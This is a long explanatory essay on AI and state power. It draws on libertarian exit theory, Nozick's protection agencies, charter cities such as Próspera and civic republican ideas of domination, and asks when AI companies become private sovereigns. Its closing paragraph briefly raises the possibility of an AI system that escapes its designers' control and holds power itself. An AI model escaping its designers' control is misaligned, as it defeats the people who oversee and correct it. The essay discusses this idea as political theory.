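# Can AI weaken state control without making AI companies the new rulers?

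## What is state control, and when does a company become a sovereign?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make people more or less dependent on governments. Software that drafts contracts, teaches, writes code and answers medical questions may let people do without some of what a state provides, and some writers, especially libertarians, hope this will weaken the state. But only a few companies build the most capable AI, so people who stop depending on a government may start depending on one of those companies instead. Whether that would be a gain depends on what states control and what it would take for a company to hold the same kind of power.

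### What states control

State control is a government's ability, backed by force, to make rules, collect taxes, and watch and punish people within its territory. Force is the classic criterion for a state. The sociologist Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines the modern state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Private parties, such as security guards, may use force only as far as the state permits.

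Force alone gives a ruler limited control. Another sociologist, Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers may do without negotiating with anyone, and an emperor who could have a subject beheaded on a whim had a great deal of it. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into daily life and carry out decisions across the whole territory. The same emperor had little infrastructural power, because subjects who stayed out of his sight were hard to reach. Leaders of modern democracies can't behead anyone, but the state can tax income at source, retrieve stored information about every resident and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day.

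Most arguments about AI and the state concern infrastructural power. States exercise it through law (binding rules and courts to apply them), money (currency and taxes), identity (deciding who counts as a citizen or qualifies for a pension) and information (records and surveillance). They keep force in reserve for people who don't comply.

Mann argued that none of these instruments inherently belongs to the state. Writing began as a tool of officials in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states, and it helped sustain despotic empires until simpler alphabets made it available to traders and village priests. Techniques have also spread from companies to states. The Soviet state's accounting and surveillance, for example, resembled methods that capitalist companies had pioneered. Mann argued that the state is distinct because it exercises authority from a center over everything inside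 a border. General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of the people who work for it, invest in it or buy from it, but it does not rule the territory around Detroit.

People who say that a technology "weakens the state" may have any of three things in mind, and the differences matter a lot here.

- **Evading a rule.** Someone hides income from the tax office. The tax office is still there and may catch them next year.
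- **Replacing a public service.** A parent uses a private tutor, or a chatbot, in place of the public school. The government can still tax the parent and regulate the tutor.
- **Removing the state's ability to rule.** Officials issue an order and nothing happens, because nobody can make it stick.

Risse and Stollenwerk (2018), in *Limited Statehood Does Not Equal Civil War*, give the best reason for distinguishing the provision of services from the ability to rule. They define statehood as the capacity to make and enforce central decisions and to control the means of violence, and treat what a state does for people as an open, factual question. Nazi Germany had a full monopoly on force but gave its Jewish population no security. Conversely, multinational companies provide health care, and private firms provide security, in places where the government can barely enforce a rule.

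On this view, statehood comes in degrees and varies by region and policy area. Risse and Stollenwerk estimate that about 85 percent of countries had some area of limited statehood in 2007. One of their examples is Greece's difficulty in collecting income tax. A single tax evader does not reduce the state's capacity, but if so many people evade that the government cannot collect the tax, it has lost control of that sector, even if its army and courts work as before.

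### How a model reaches its user

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, and it takes a long chain of companies to produce it and deliver it to users. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips used, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced ones. Cloud companies and some AI developers install thousands of these chips in data centers, which need large and steady supplies of electricity. A developer uses the chips to train a model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. The finished parameters are the model's weights. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google today.

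Most users have hosted access, which lets them use a model without access to its weights. They type a request into an application, which sends it to a data center and returns the reply the model computes there. The application may belong to the model's developer or to another company that pays the developer for each request.

Several of these layers contain a chokepoint, a part of a system that lets whoever controls it stop or change what everyone else does with the system. Computing capacity is one example. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at 63 percent of the world's cloud market, and notes that Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service onto Amazon's cloud. Governments also control chokepoints. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. A frontier developer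 may therefore control access for millions of users and still depend on a supplier or an export license that it doesn't control.

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse a customer, change how the model behaves, or retire it. Customers may also know little about the model they are using. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method, which also makes outside oversight harder.

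The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the trained parameters, so others can run and change the model without the developer's consent. A downloaded copy keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or objects to the user. The user still needs to own or rent chips, and has no right to the next, better version, which the developer might not publish.

### Four questions

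At what point does control of one of these layers amount to rule? Political scientists have no agreed threshold, and the test that follows is this reference's own. A private technological sovereign, as the term is used here, is a company or person whose control of a technology lets them rule people who cannot practicably leave, appeal, or have them overruled. Four questions pick one out:

1. Can the provider stop or change the service alone?
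2. Can users leave at a bearable cost?
3. Can they contest a decision before someone independent?
4. Can anyone compel the provider to obey?

Leaving a government, company or network for another is called exit, and its cost decides how much protection it gives. "Leave" should also cover doing without the service altogether, since otherwise the only publisher of some obscure puzzle would count as a sovereign over its fans. All four questions ask what a provider could do, whatever it has done so far. (Civic republican philosophers have a word for living under someone's power to interfere at will, used or unused: domination.)

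Here are rough answers for four very different providers.

| Provider | Acts alone? | Bearable exit? | Independent appeal? | Can anyone compel it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local baker | Yes | Yes, down the street | Courts, seldom needed | Yes |
| Electricity utility | Only within a regulator's rules | Hardly: move house or generate your own power | Regulator and courts | Yes |
| East India Company in Bengal, around 1770 | Yes | No, short of abandoning home and land | Almost none | In principle Parliament, which had barely tried |
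| Hosted AI service | Mostly, within its contracts | Easy for a casual user, hard for an organization built around it | Courts, slowly | Its home government more than others |

An electricity utility shows that dependence alone does not make a company sovereign. A household needs electricity far more than it needs any particular baker, and usually only one set of wires can supply it. But the company that owns those wires cannot use them to rule if a regulator sets its prices and limits disconnections, and a court can reverse wrongful disconnections.

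The East India Company is the clearest historical case of a company that ruled. It was one of several "company-states", corporations that European monarchs chartered with sovereign power to wage war and conduct diplomacy, according to Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, which summarizes the work of the historians Phillips and Sharman. The English company began with trading posts, and its victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 gave it control of the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. Farmers in Bengal could not switch to a competitor. By 1803 the company had a private army of about 260,000 men, according to the encyclopedia article *East India Company*.

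On the fourth question, the Company's position changed after a financial crisis in 1772 left it needing a loan. In 1773 Parliament made the loan conditional on recognition that the British state had ultimate authority over the Indian territories, which the state then leased back to the Company for £40,000 every two years. An act of 1784 added a Board of Control, six government appointees who could monitor and direct Company policy. The Crown took over the territories outright in 1858.

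That history is less reassuring than it first looks. Many of the members of Parliament who were supposed to restrain the Company had a stake in it. According to World History Encyclopedia, 23 percent were its employees or shareholders in the 1770s. And when the British government gained the power to give the Company orders, farmers in Bengal gained very little, because they had no vote in Britain and the government did not answer to the people the Company ruled.

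A hosted AI service falls somewhere between the baker and the Company, and its position differs between users and between countries. A person who uses a chatbot to plan meals can move to a rival in minutes. A hospital or ministry that has built its records, staff training and software around one model may need months to leave, and must accept the provider's decisions in the meantime. The answer to the fourth question also varies, depending on the government. Singh and Reuel list many measures that governments could use against AI companies, among them antitrust suits, fines, compulsory safety evaluations, and control over chips and the electricity grid. Most of these measures work best for a government that has the company, its chips or its data centers within reach, and many governments have none of the three. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024)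 quotes a French government commission's conclusion that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty". The same developer can therefore be an ordinary regulated business to one country and something closer to a sovereign to another.

### The "technopolar" thesis and its critics

The best-known claim that technology companies have already crossed the line comes from Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. In a 2021 essay he described a "technopolar" world, in which a handful of companies rival states for geopolitical influence, and suggested thinking of the biggest ones as similar to states. His main exhibit at the time was the response to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, when companies acted against accounts and services on their own decision, with no government telling them to. (How platforms came to make such rules is a story of its own.)

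Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, later provided a stronger example. Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, says that Starlink kept Ukraine online after Russia's invasion in 2022, and that Musk then refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Atal and colleagues instead say that Musk cut off access Ukrainian forces already had, to thwart a counteroffensive. These may be two separate incidents. Either way, one man made the decision, the Ukrainian army had no ready substitute, and no tribunal could hear its complaint. It is less clear what the US government could have done. Pentagon officials tried to persuade Musk, and one recalled that they could not even accuse him of breach of contract, but neither account describes Washington issuing him a binding order.

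The usual objection to Bremmer is that companies have no territory or army. Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, argued in a column excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that corporations owe even their legal existence to rules that governments make and enforce. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, suddenly could not get chips because a government had blocked the sales. Drezner, in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, added that Beijing had kept a firm grip on TikTok's algorithm and that Musk was careful not to anger any government he could not safely ignore. Companies are also short-lived compared with states. In his contribution to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, Drezner finds that none of the ten largest corporations of 1980 were still in the top ten in 2025, while eight of the ten largest national economies were.

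A defender of Bremmer might grant that this objection shows no AI company is a state, or looks likely to become one soon. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies that bought enough land and invested $1 billion run their own courts and school districts, and he had to back down almost at once. But the objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that the four questions test. Starlink's owner needed no soldiers or land to decide what a national army could do on a given day. His power covered one function, and a customer with an alternative would have escaped it, whereas a state's power covers nearly everything within its borders and is backed by the threat of prison.

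Bremmer has since moved away from the view that companies are pushing states aside. By 2025 he worried instead that the two were merging, with technology leaders capturing public power in the United States and the Communist Party directing the companies in China. *How technology is reshaping the world order* (Bradford, 2026) describes a milder form of this, in which governments hesitate to restrain technology companies partly because they rely on them for economic growth and national security. This is a problem for the fourth question, which assumes that whoever can compel the provider is a separate party with some reason to do so. A government that is the provider's partner may have full legal power to overrule a decision but no wish to use it, and the user affected by the decision is then no better off than if the power did not exist.

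## Why do libertarians want technology to weaken the state?

Libertarians hold that nobody may use force against a peaceful person or take that person's property, and that governments get no exemption. Some of them want a small state that runs police, courts and an army and little else. Others want no state at all. Since the 1980s a number of them have put more hope in technology than in elections. No single text contains their whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

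1. States hold a monopoly of force within their borders, and they misuse it.
2. A vote gives an individual almost no protection against that misuse.
3. The ability to leave disciplines a ruler better than a vote does.
4. Technology makes leaving cheaper.
5. So technology that escapes the state enlarges freedom.

The conclusion also needs a premise that many versions leave unstated, which is that nobody else takes over the power the state loses.

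### Misused force and weak votes

The first half of premise 1 is Weber's definition of the state, which few people dispute. The second half is more disputed, because libertarians count much ordinary taxation and regulation as misuse, and most other people don't.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that even decent officials usually know less than the people whose choices they override. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular times and places, such as which machine stands idle or which ship has room for half a load. This knowledge is spread among millions of people, and no central office could collect it in time. Prices let people coordinate without one. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

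Hayek aimed his argument at central planning, and he never called for abolishing the state. He wanted a government that enforced general rules, and he was willing to let it guarantee a minimum income. His argument also counts against a company that plans for people who have no alternative to it.

Arithmetic supports premise 2. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The economist David Friedman had already illustrated the consequence of such low odds in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973). If ten thousand people voted on which car to buy and all had to buy the winner, none of them would have much reason to study cars, since one vote would almost never change the result.

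I think this shows only that my own vote hardly protects me. I may still be much safer in a country where millions of other people can vote the government out.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, objected to what majorities want. That problem would disappear in a country full of libertarians, but Friedman's would remain. In *The Education of a Libertarian*, which the Cato Institute published in 2009, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He described welfare recipients and women as hard for libertarians to win over, and later added that he wasn't proposing to take away anyone's vote.

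### Can technology make leaving cheap?

The economist Charles Tiebout gave premise 3 its standard form in "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956). Households choose among towns much as shoppers choose among stores, and a town that taxes heavily for poor services loses residents. Tiebout assumed that moving is free, that people know what every town offers, that there are plenty of towns, and that nobody's income depends on where they live. Countries fail nearly all of these conditions. (Whether companies do any better is a question that civic republicans press.)

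Premise 4 is the hope that technology will make Tiebout's assumptions truer. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, based this hope on cryptography in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*. He dated it to mid-1988 and read it out in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. May predicted that two people would be able to trade and sign contracts over untraceable networks without learning each other's legal names, and would rely on reputation to decide whom to trust. A tax office can't collect taxes if it can't find out who earned what. May conceded that drug dealers and extortionists would use the same tools, but he did not think that would stop the tools from spreading.

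John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, went further in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), telling governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He was responding to a new US telecommunications law that, he complained, would punish swearing online with a $250,000 fine. Yet near the end he declared only "virtual selves" immune, "even as we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". That is a major concession, because a government that can jail the person at the keyboard can usually influence what that person types. The US Supreme Court, itself part of the state, struck down the law's indecency rules in 1997.

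The most detailed version of premise 4 is *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*. They argued that the size of governments depends on how profitable violence is. Gunpowder made it profitable to conquer large territories, and industry made those territories easy to tax because factories are hard to move abroad. But the owner of encrypted digital money can move it in seconds, and a soldier can't seize it without the key. Governments would therefore have to treat rich taxpayers as customers. The book encourages these taxpayers to look for a cheaper government by calculating that $5,000 a year in tax over forty years costs someone about $2.2 million if they could have earned 10 percent on the money.

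So far the prediction has failed. Taxes take about a third of national income in the rich countries of the OECD, as they did in the late 1990s. Governments also learned to use computers. Tax authorities in more than a hundred countries now send each other data on foreigners' bank accounts, which is a large gain in what Mann called infrastructural power.

These writers also had encryption and the internet in mind. Encryption runs on any laptop, but training a frontier AI model takes a data center. Thiel noticed this difference early, saying in a 2018 debate at Stanford that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. If he's right, premise 4 may hold for one technology and fail for the other.

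### How Nozick gets a state out of anarchy

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if the state disappeared, another could grow in its place without anyone intending it or violating anyone's rights.

He begins with people who have rights to their lives and property and may punish whoever wrongs them. But people judge their own cases in their own favor, and the weak can't punish the strong. So neighbors form associations whose members answer one another's calls for help. Members tire of being on call, and one quarrelsome member can drag the rest into a feud. Entrepreneurs then offer protection for a fee, with paid staff and a procedure for deciding who is in the right.

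Sooner or later clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies reach opposite verdicts. Nozick considers three outcomes:

- The agencies fight and one regularly wins. The loser's clients switch to the winner.
- Each wins near its own base. Clients on the wrong side move or switch, and a border forms.
- They are evenly matched. Fighting is costly and settles nothing, so both agree to obey a common judge, and in effect they become branches of one legal system.

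In all three cases, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under one system, because the value of an agency's protection depends on how strong it is relative to its rivals. The second-best protector may be worth very little to a client whose opponent has hired the best, whereas the second-best car still gets its owner to work. The weaker agency loses customers, which weakens it further. Nozick calls the winner the dominant protective association.

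Some people never join the dominant agency and still punish wrongdoers on their own authority, so it isn't a state yet. Nozick argues that the agency may restrain them because everyone has a moral right to resist punishment by a procedure that is too likely to convict the innocent. The agency exercises this right for its clients when it forbids outsiders to punish them by methods it distrusts. Outsiders have the same right, but only the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgment every time, so its monopoly comes from its strength. Nozick calls the result an ultraminimal state, which protects only those who pay.

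The ban leaves the outsiders worse off, since they can no longer fully defend themselves against the agency's clients. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, whoever forbids a merely risky activity must compensate the people disadvantaged by the ban. Usually the cheapest way is to protect them as well, and charge them no more than they would have spent on protecting themselves. Once the agency does this, it protects everyone in its territory, and Nozick counts it as a minimal state. Paying clients now subsidize other people's protection, which Nozick regards as compensation owed for the ban rather than redistribution.

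### What the market anarchists answer

Market anarchists want private firms to supply even law and policing, and they don't accept that one firm must come to dominate. Friedman described such a market a year before Nozick's book appeared. In his example, a man's television disappears, his agency identifies a thief, and the thief's agency insists its client is innocent. The agencies could fight, but guards demand high pay for risking their lives, and customers will leave an agency that charges them for wars. Agencies that expect to meet again therefore agree in advance on an arbitrator.

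Nozick's third case includes agreements like this, and he says they turn the agencies into one system. Friedman thinks whether that matters depends on how many agencies there are. Two or three agencies covering the whole United States could conspire to become a government, but if there were ten thousand, customers of any group that tried it would hire another agency to protect them from that group. Friedman guessed that the number would be closer to ten thousand than to three, partly because large police forces don't seem to do a better job than small ones.

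The economist Tyler Cowen objected in "Law as a Public Good" (1992) that agencies able to cooperate on arbitration can also cooperate to shut out newcomers. Friedman replied that each arbitration agreement is between two agencies, so there is no central group to expel anyone from.

Other anarchists attacked the later steps. Murray Rothbard pointed out that real states grew out of conquest, so the derivation would justify none of them even if it were sound. He also denied that anyone may forbid conduct merely because it is risky. Roy Childs argued that the process could reverse. A new agency could copy the dominant agency's procedures and charge less. Since its methods would be just as reliable, the dominant agency would have no grounds to ban it, and the monopoly would dissolve.

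I think Childs is right about the grounds, but he mostly doesn't answer Nozick's point about strength. Even a new agency with perfect procedures can't promise much to a client in a dispute with the strongest agency.

Friedman's favorite historical case is medieval Iceland, which had courts and laws but no king or police. Free farmers could choose among several dozen chieftains, who sold legal and political support. The system lasted about three centuries. It ended in the 1260s, after a handful of families had acquired most of the chieftaincies and fought a civil war, and Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler. Friedman could find some support in how long the system lasted, and Nozick in how power became concentrated.

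### Would firms selling AI protection go the same way?

A firm's AI could repel hackers, detect fraud and bargain with other people's AI on its customers' behalf. No AI company today is a protection agency in Nozick's sense, because none punishes wrongdoers for its clients and all rely on state courts to enforce their contracts. Still, the steps he describes are a decent guide to how such a market might develop.

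The step about relative strength applies to AI wherever customers face opponents, because a good defensive model may be nearly useless against an attacker with a much better one. It doesn't apply to translation or tutoring, where second best is fine. Costs also favor a few large firms. Training a leading model is extremely expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the firm with the most customers can spend the most on its next model. This counts against Friedman's guess of ten thousand. Distance also protects weaker firms less, because software can defend a client on another continent about as well as one next door.

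Some forces could keep power from concentrating in a few AI companies. A customer can run several defensive programs at once, which is hard to do with armies. Open-weight models let small firms start with a good model without paying to train it, and Vitalik Buterin's essay "Balance of power" builds on the broader hope of spreading technology widely. I don't know whether these forces would outweigh the ones that concentrate power.

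The steps in Nozick's argument that concentrate power seem to apply to AI firms better than the last step, compensation, which is supposed to make the result fair. A dominant firm could easily refuse to let its customers' software deal with outside AI systems that it judged unsafe, and sometimes it would be right. But nothing in the market would make it compensate the people it shut out. Nozick presented compensation as a moral duty and admitted that an agency might neglect it.

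### No ruler, or a ruler you can leave

Libertarians who like the same technologies can disagree about corporate power. May, Rothbard and David Friedman want no ruler of any kind, and would object to a company that nobody could overrule as much as to a government. Others accept a corporate ruler, even an unelected one, as long as people chose to come and are free to leave.

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger, stated the second view most bluntly in 2008. He proposed replacing countries with thousands of small territories, each owned by a corporation that would ignore its residents' opinions, and described the design as "all 'exit,' no 'voice.'" Patri Friedman, David's son, takes the milder view that government is an industry with too few competitors. In 2008 he co-founded the Seasteading Institute to build new communities at sea, and Thiel gave it money (Cavanaugh, 2011).

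Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, turned this view into a plan in *The Network State* (2022). A founder gathers an online community. The community learns to act together, for instance by bargaining as a group, then crowdfunds property in many places and links the sites online. Members sign a contract in code, consenting to be governed. DAOs, which put rules and funds on a blockchain, have tried something similar. Finally, the community wins diplomatic recognition from an existing state, which no project has yet done. Srinivasan makes recognition part of the definition, so nobody can found a network state without a government's agreement.

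People who build at sea without government permission have had a hard time. In 2019 a couple moved into a small floating home off Phuket, in waters its backers considered international. Thailand called the home a threat to its sovereignty, and the navy towed it away while the couple hid. The Seasteading Institute had asked French Polynesia for permission first, and the government signed a preliminary agreement in 2017 but then let it lapse.

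### Próspera in 2026

The most ambitious attempt on land is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born fund manager, founded it. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile history of the zones, lists Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the leading figures behind Próspera's venture funding.

Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* (2025) describes how Próspera works. Personal income tax is 5 percent. Companies in regulated industries must buy liability insurance, and they can choose the rules of any of 36 countries or submit their own for approval. Retired Arizona judges hear cases online. One resident business owner, a Slovak Bitcoin miner, said he felt "more like a client" than he had under governments. In David Friedman's market, the two sides' agencies agree on a judge, but Aceris Law's *Arbitration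 in Próspera* (2026) explains that in Próspera arbitration is the default for many disputes, even if the parties' contract doesn't mention it.

Residents have some voice, but the company keeps a veto. Próspera (2026) describes a nine-member council. Residents will eventually elect five members, and the company side appoints the other four. New rules need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the five elected members can't pass anything alone. Residents can repeal any rule by direct vote only once the population reaches ten thousand. In March 2026 Próspera counted 2,399 residents, of whom only 255 were physical residents and the rest were various kinds of e-residents.

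The Honduran state made all of this possible. Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow self-governing zones, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012. That December Congress removed four of the judges, and in 2013 it passed a new version, the law on Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs). A government-appointed committee approved Próspera in December 2017. The committee also appoints the zone's top official and reviews most of its rules.

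A new government repealed the law in 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional with retroactive effect (Deloitte, 2024). Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows charter cities, observed in *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025) that under each government, a friendly court had ruled as that government wanted. Próspera ZEDE's *Honduran Supreme Court's ZEDE Ruling Threatens Livelihoods of Thousands of Honduran Families* (2024) insisted that the ruling didn't apply to the zone, because Honduran law had guaranteed it 50 years of legal stability.

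The company turned to other states to enforce that guarantee. It is suing Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, under a trade treaty between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It has also spent at least $500,000 lobbying in Washington. The claim began at about $11 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's GDP. Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) now puts it at $1.6 billion, but IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gives $10.8 billion, so I treat the amount as unsettled.

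In 2026 the Honduran state has both supported and opposed Próspera. President Nasry Asfura signed the ICSID treaty again in March, after the previous government had withdrawn. On July 17 his economic development secretary signed an agreement with Próspera. According to *Próspera* (Pineda, 2026), a critical editorial for Radio Progreso, the agreement recognizes the zone as a go-between for foreign investors. Two months later the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurpation of public functions against two Próspera officials, after one of them took an oath as the zone's "civil prosecutor". The lawyers argued that the court had voided the zones from the start, so no appointment made under the zone law is valid, according to *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026). Próspera asked for talks. It is still open and growing, but its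 legal basis is in dispute.

Some early supporters of charter cities expected this. Mark Lutter, who once worked with Brimen and now heads the Charter Cities Institute, told Bloomberg that a charter city depends on a good relationship with its host country. Paul Romer, the Nobel-winning economist who first promoted the idea in Honduras, called the hope of being free of the government a "libertarian fantasy". The zone also depends on local infrastructure. Roatán's mayor complained that it uses the island's roads, airport and garbage dump but pays the municipality no taxes.

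Próspera's defenders can fairly say that its residents and companies all signed up voluntarily, but the roughly 600 people of Crawfish Rock, the fishing village next door, did not. A right to leave Próspera doesn't help them, because they never joined it. They have fought with the company over groundwater, and though some have found work there, others fear for their land. Vanessa Cardenas, president of the village council, told Bloomberg Law that the villagers had lived peacefully and never sought the project out.

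## Why do civic republicans doubt that a weaker state makes people freer?

Civic republicans expect that when a state loses power over people, somebody else will usually gain that power, whereas the libertarian case assumes that nobody will. Civic republicanism goes back to ancient Rome and has no connection with the US Republican Party. It defines freedom as having no master, whether that master is a king, a husband, an employer or a software company.

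### The kindly master

Civic republicans' standard example is a slave whose master is kind. The master lets him work when he likes and go where he likes, and never punishes him. Republicans say the slave still isn't free at all, because he does everything by the master's permission. He has good reason to flatter the master and watch his mood. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, he would be free for as long as the master stayed kind.

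The slave lacks what Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive this tradition, calls freedom as non-domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. The capacity counts even if it is never used. A neighbor who could burn your house down but would go to prison for it does not dominate you, because he can't do it with impunity.

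In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines the remaining terms. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten any of these. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house, making contracts and managing your own affairs. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of their power to interfere. Pettit calls this the eyeball test. It doesn't require perfect protection, and trivial penalties don't count.

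One person can also interfere with another without dominating him. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) retells Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him the key that evening, she interferes with him, but on his terms. Unlike many libertarians, republicans don't count every law or tax as a loss of freedom, because a law that citizens control can likewise interfere with them on their own terms.

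### Private masters and public ones

Civic republicans distinguish *dominium*, which is domination by private parties, from *imperium*, which is domination by the state. A state protects people from dominium with laws such as those on crime, contracts and employment. But any state strong enough to do that is also strong enough to dominate them itself.

Pettit's answer to imperium is to constrain the state. Citizens need a right to leave, so that the state can't trap them, and general laws and independent courts, so that officials can't single people out. They also need elections and the freedom to challenge decisions, so that rulers can't choose laws as they please. If these constraints work, a woman who learns that the government will build a prison near her house has good reason to blame bad luck rather than officials' ill will.

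Weakening the state can therefore make people more or less free. A government that can no longer read everyone's mail has one less means of dominating its citizens (imperium), but if it also can't enforce employment law, workers are more exposed to domination by their employers (dominium). Some technologies would have both effects. The untraceable payments that Tim May hoped for would hide a dissident's donations from the police and an employer's unpaid wages from the labor inspector. Even Nozick's dominant protection agency would be a master in the republican sense if its clients and neighbors had no control over it, however much compensation it paid.

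### An AI provider that behaves well

An AI company that has always kept prices low, protected data and suspended accounts only for good reason can still change its model or close an account at will. If its users depend on the service and nobody can overrule the company, their position resembles that of a slave with a kind master, though with far less at stake.

Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that chatbots already govern people in a modest way. When a model refuses to draw a celebrity's face, the user loses an option under vague terms applied by a machine, and has no recourse. Lazar measures such power by degree (how much it can do to someone), scope (how much of their life it touches) and concentration (how many people one party has it over). Refusing a picture involves a very low degree of power. Scope grows as people hand over more of their work and reading to an assistant.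 Concentration is already extreme, since a few executives can change the rules for everyone at once.

In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot built on ChatGPT make the decisions. OpenAI blocked his access. Miller's own name stayed on the ballot and he lost, so Hamilton overstates the case in concluding that the company removed a potential candidate from the ballot. Many people would agree with OpenAI's decision, but civic republicans object that no voter or election official had any say in it.

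During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps that could trace an infected person's contacts, but such apps worked well only with software from Apple and Google. The two companies chose a design that kept the data on people's phones, so health officials could not combine it with their own tracing. A libertarian might approve, since private companies had stopped governments from building a central record of who met whom. Lazar objects that the decision wasn't the companies' to make, whether or not they struck the right balance between privacy and contact tracing. He thinks good ends aren't enough, because power must also be exercised by the right people through the right procedures.

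Aytac (2022) argues in *Digital Domination* that technology companies can dominate people even if, as their defenders may say, they have given people far more options than they have taken away. A loan widens a borrower's choices on the day she gets it, but the lender dominates her if he can afterwards use the debt to push her around. Aytac also doubts that companies can solve the problem by setting up their own appeals bodies, such as Facebook's Oversight Board, because these bodies depend on the continued goodwill of the executives they are meant to check.

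### Employers, platforms and software

Civic republicans worried about private rulers long before people worried about software. In *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, lectures that became the book *Private Government*, Elizabeth Anderson (2015) described the ordinary company, where most Americans work, as a government. In her description, this government gives almost everyone a superior, whose orders can change without notice. Those below cannot vote the superior out or, with few exceptions, complain to a court. The government also owns all the assets and plans all the production.

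She also recounts that early champions of free markets, such as the Levellers in the 1640s and later Adam Smith and Thomas Paine, expected markets to free people from masters. They pictured a country of craftsmen, merchants and small workshops, and Smith's pin factory had ten employees. Then the Industrial Revolution made large firms cheaper to run than small ones, and most people went to work for somebody else. Frontier AI depends on data centers, which could favor large firms in much the same way and defeat May and Barlow's hopes.

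*Artificial Sovereigns* (Rahman, 2018) describes how American reformers in the Progressive Era concluded that railroads and other large companies had acquired the powers of a sovereign without a sovereign's constitutional limits. The reformers used regulators, antitrust law and unions to let people subject to that power challenge its use, rather than trying to abolish it. This approach is why an electricity company can't cut off a household at will. Rahman wants the same for technology companies, and would ban technologies whose power nobody can challenge. Libertarians will point out that a government able to do that is itself powerful, and that somebody has to challenge its decisions too.

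Aytac adds a reason to think that dominium and imperium can grow together. Citizens restrain a government partly by arguing in public, and much public argument takes place on a few social media platforms. A company that can silence or bury a political post has power over people as citizens, not only as customers. Aytac calls this quasi-public domination. It is milder than state censorship, since a platform's harshest penalty is to close an account. But it weakens citizens' ability to restrain their government, so users may become subject to the company's power without becoming any safer from the state's. If people come to rely on AI assistants to choose and summarize their news, as Lazar expects, the same argument will apply to the companies that run the assistants.

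Maas (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that the basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, including seemingly innocent ones, that nobody can hold to account because regulation is ineffective. Maas concludes that, since every citizen needs these liberties, the systems dominate everyone in a digital society.

One difficulty with so broad a claim is whether software can be a master. For Pettit, a master must be an agent that knows it has the power to interfere. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, two philosophers Hamilton discusses, argue that automated rule could even reduce domination, provided citizens can challenge its decisions, because a program has no will of its own and no bad moods. Lazar replies that a system that has learned its own behavior and escaped its designers' control may hold power itself. The question hardly matters in most present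 cases, because a bank or a ministry chose the software and can switch it off.

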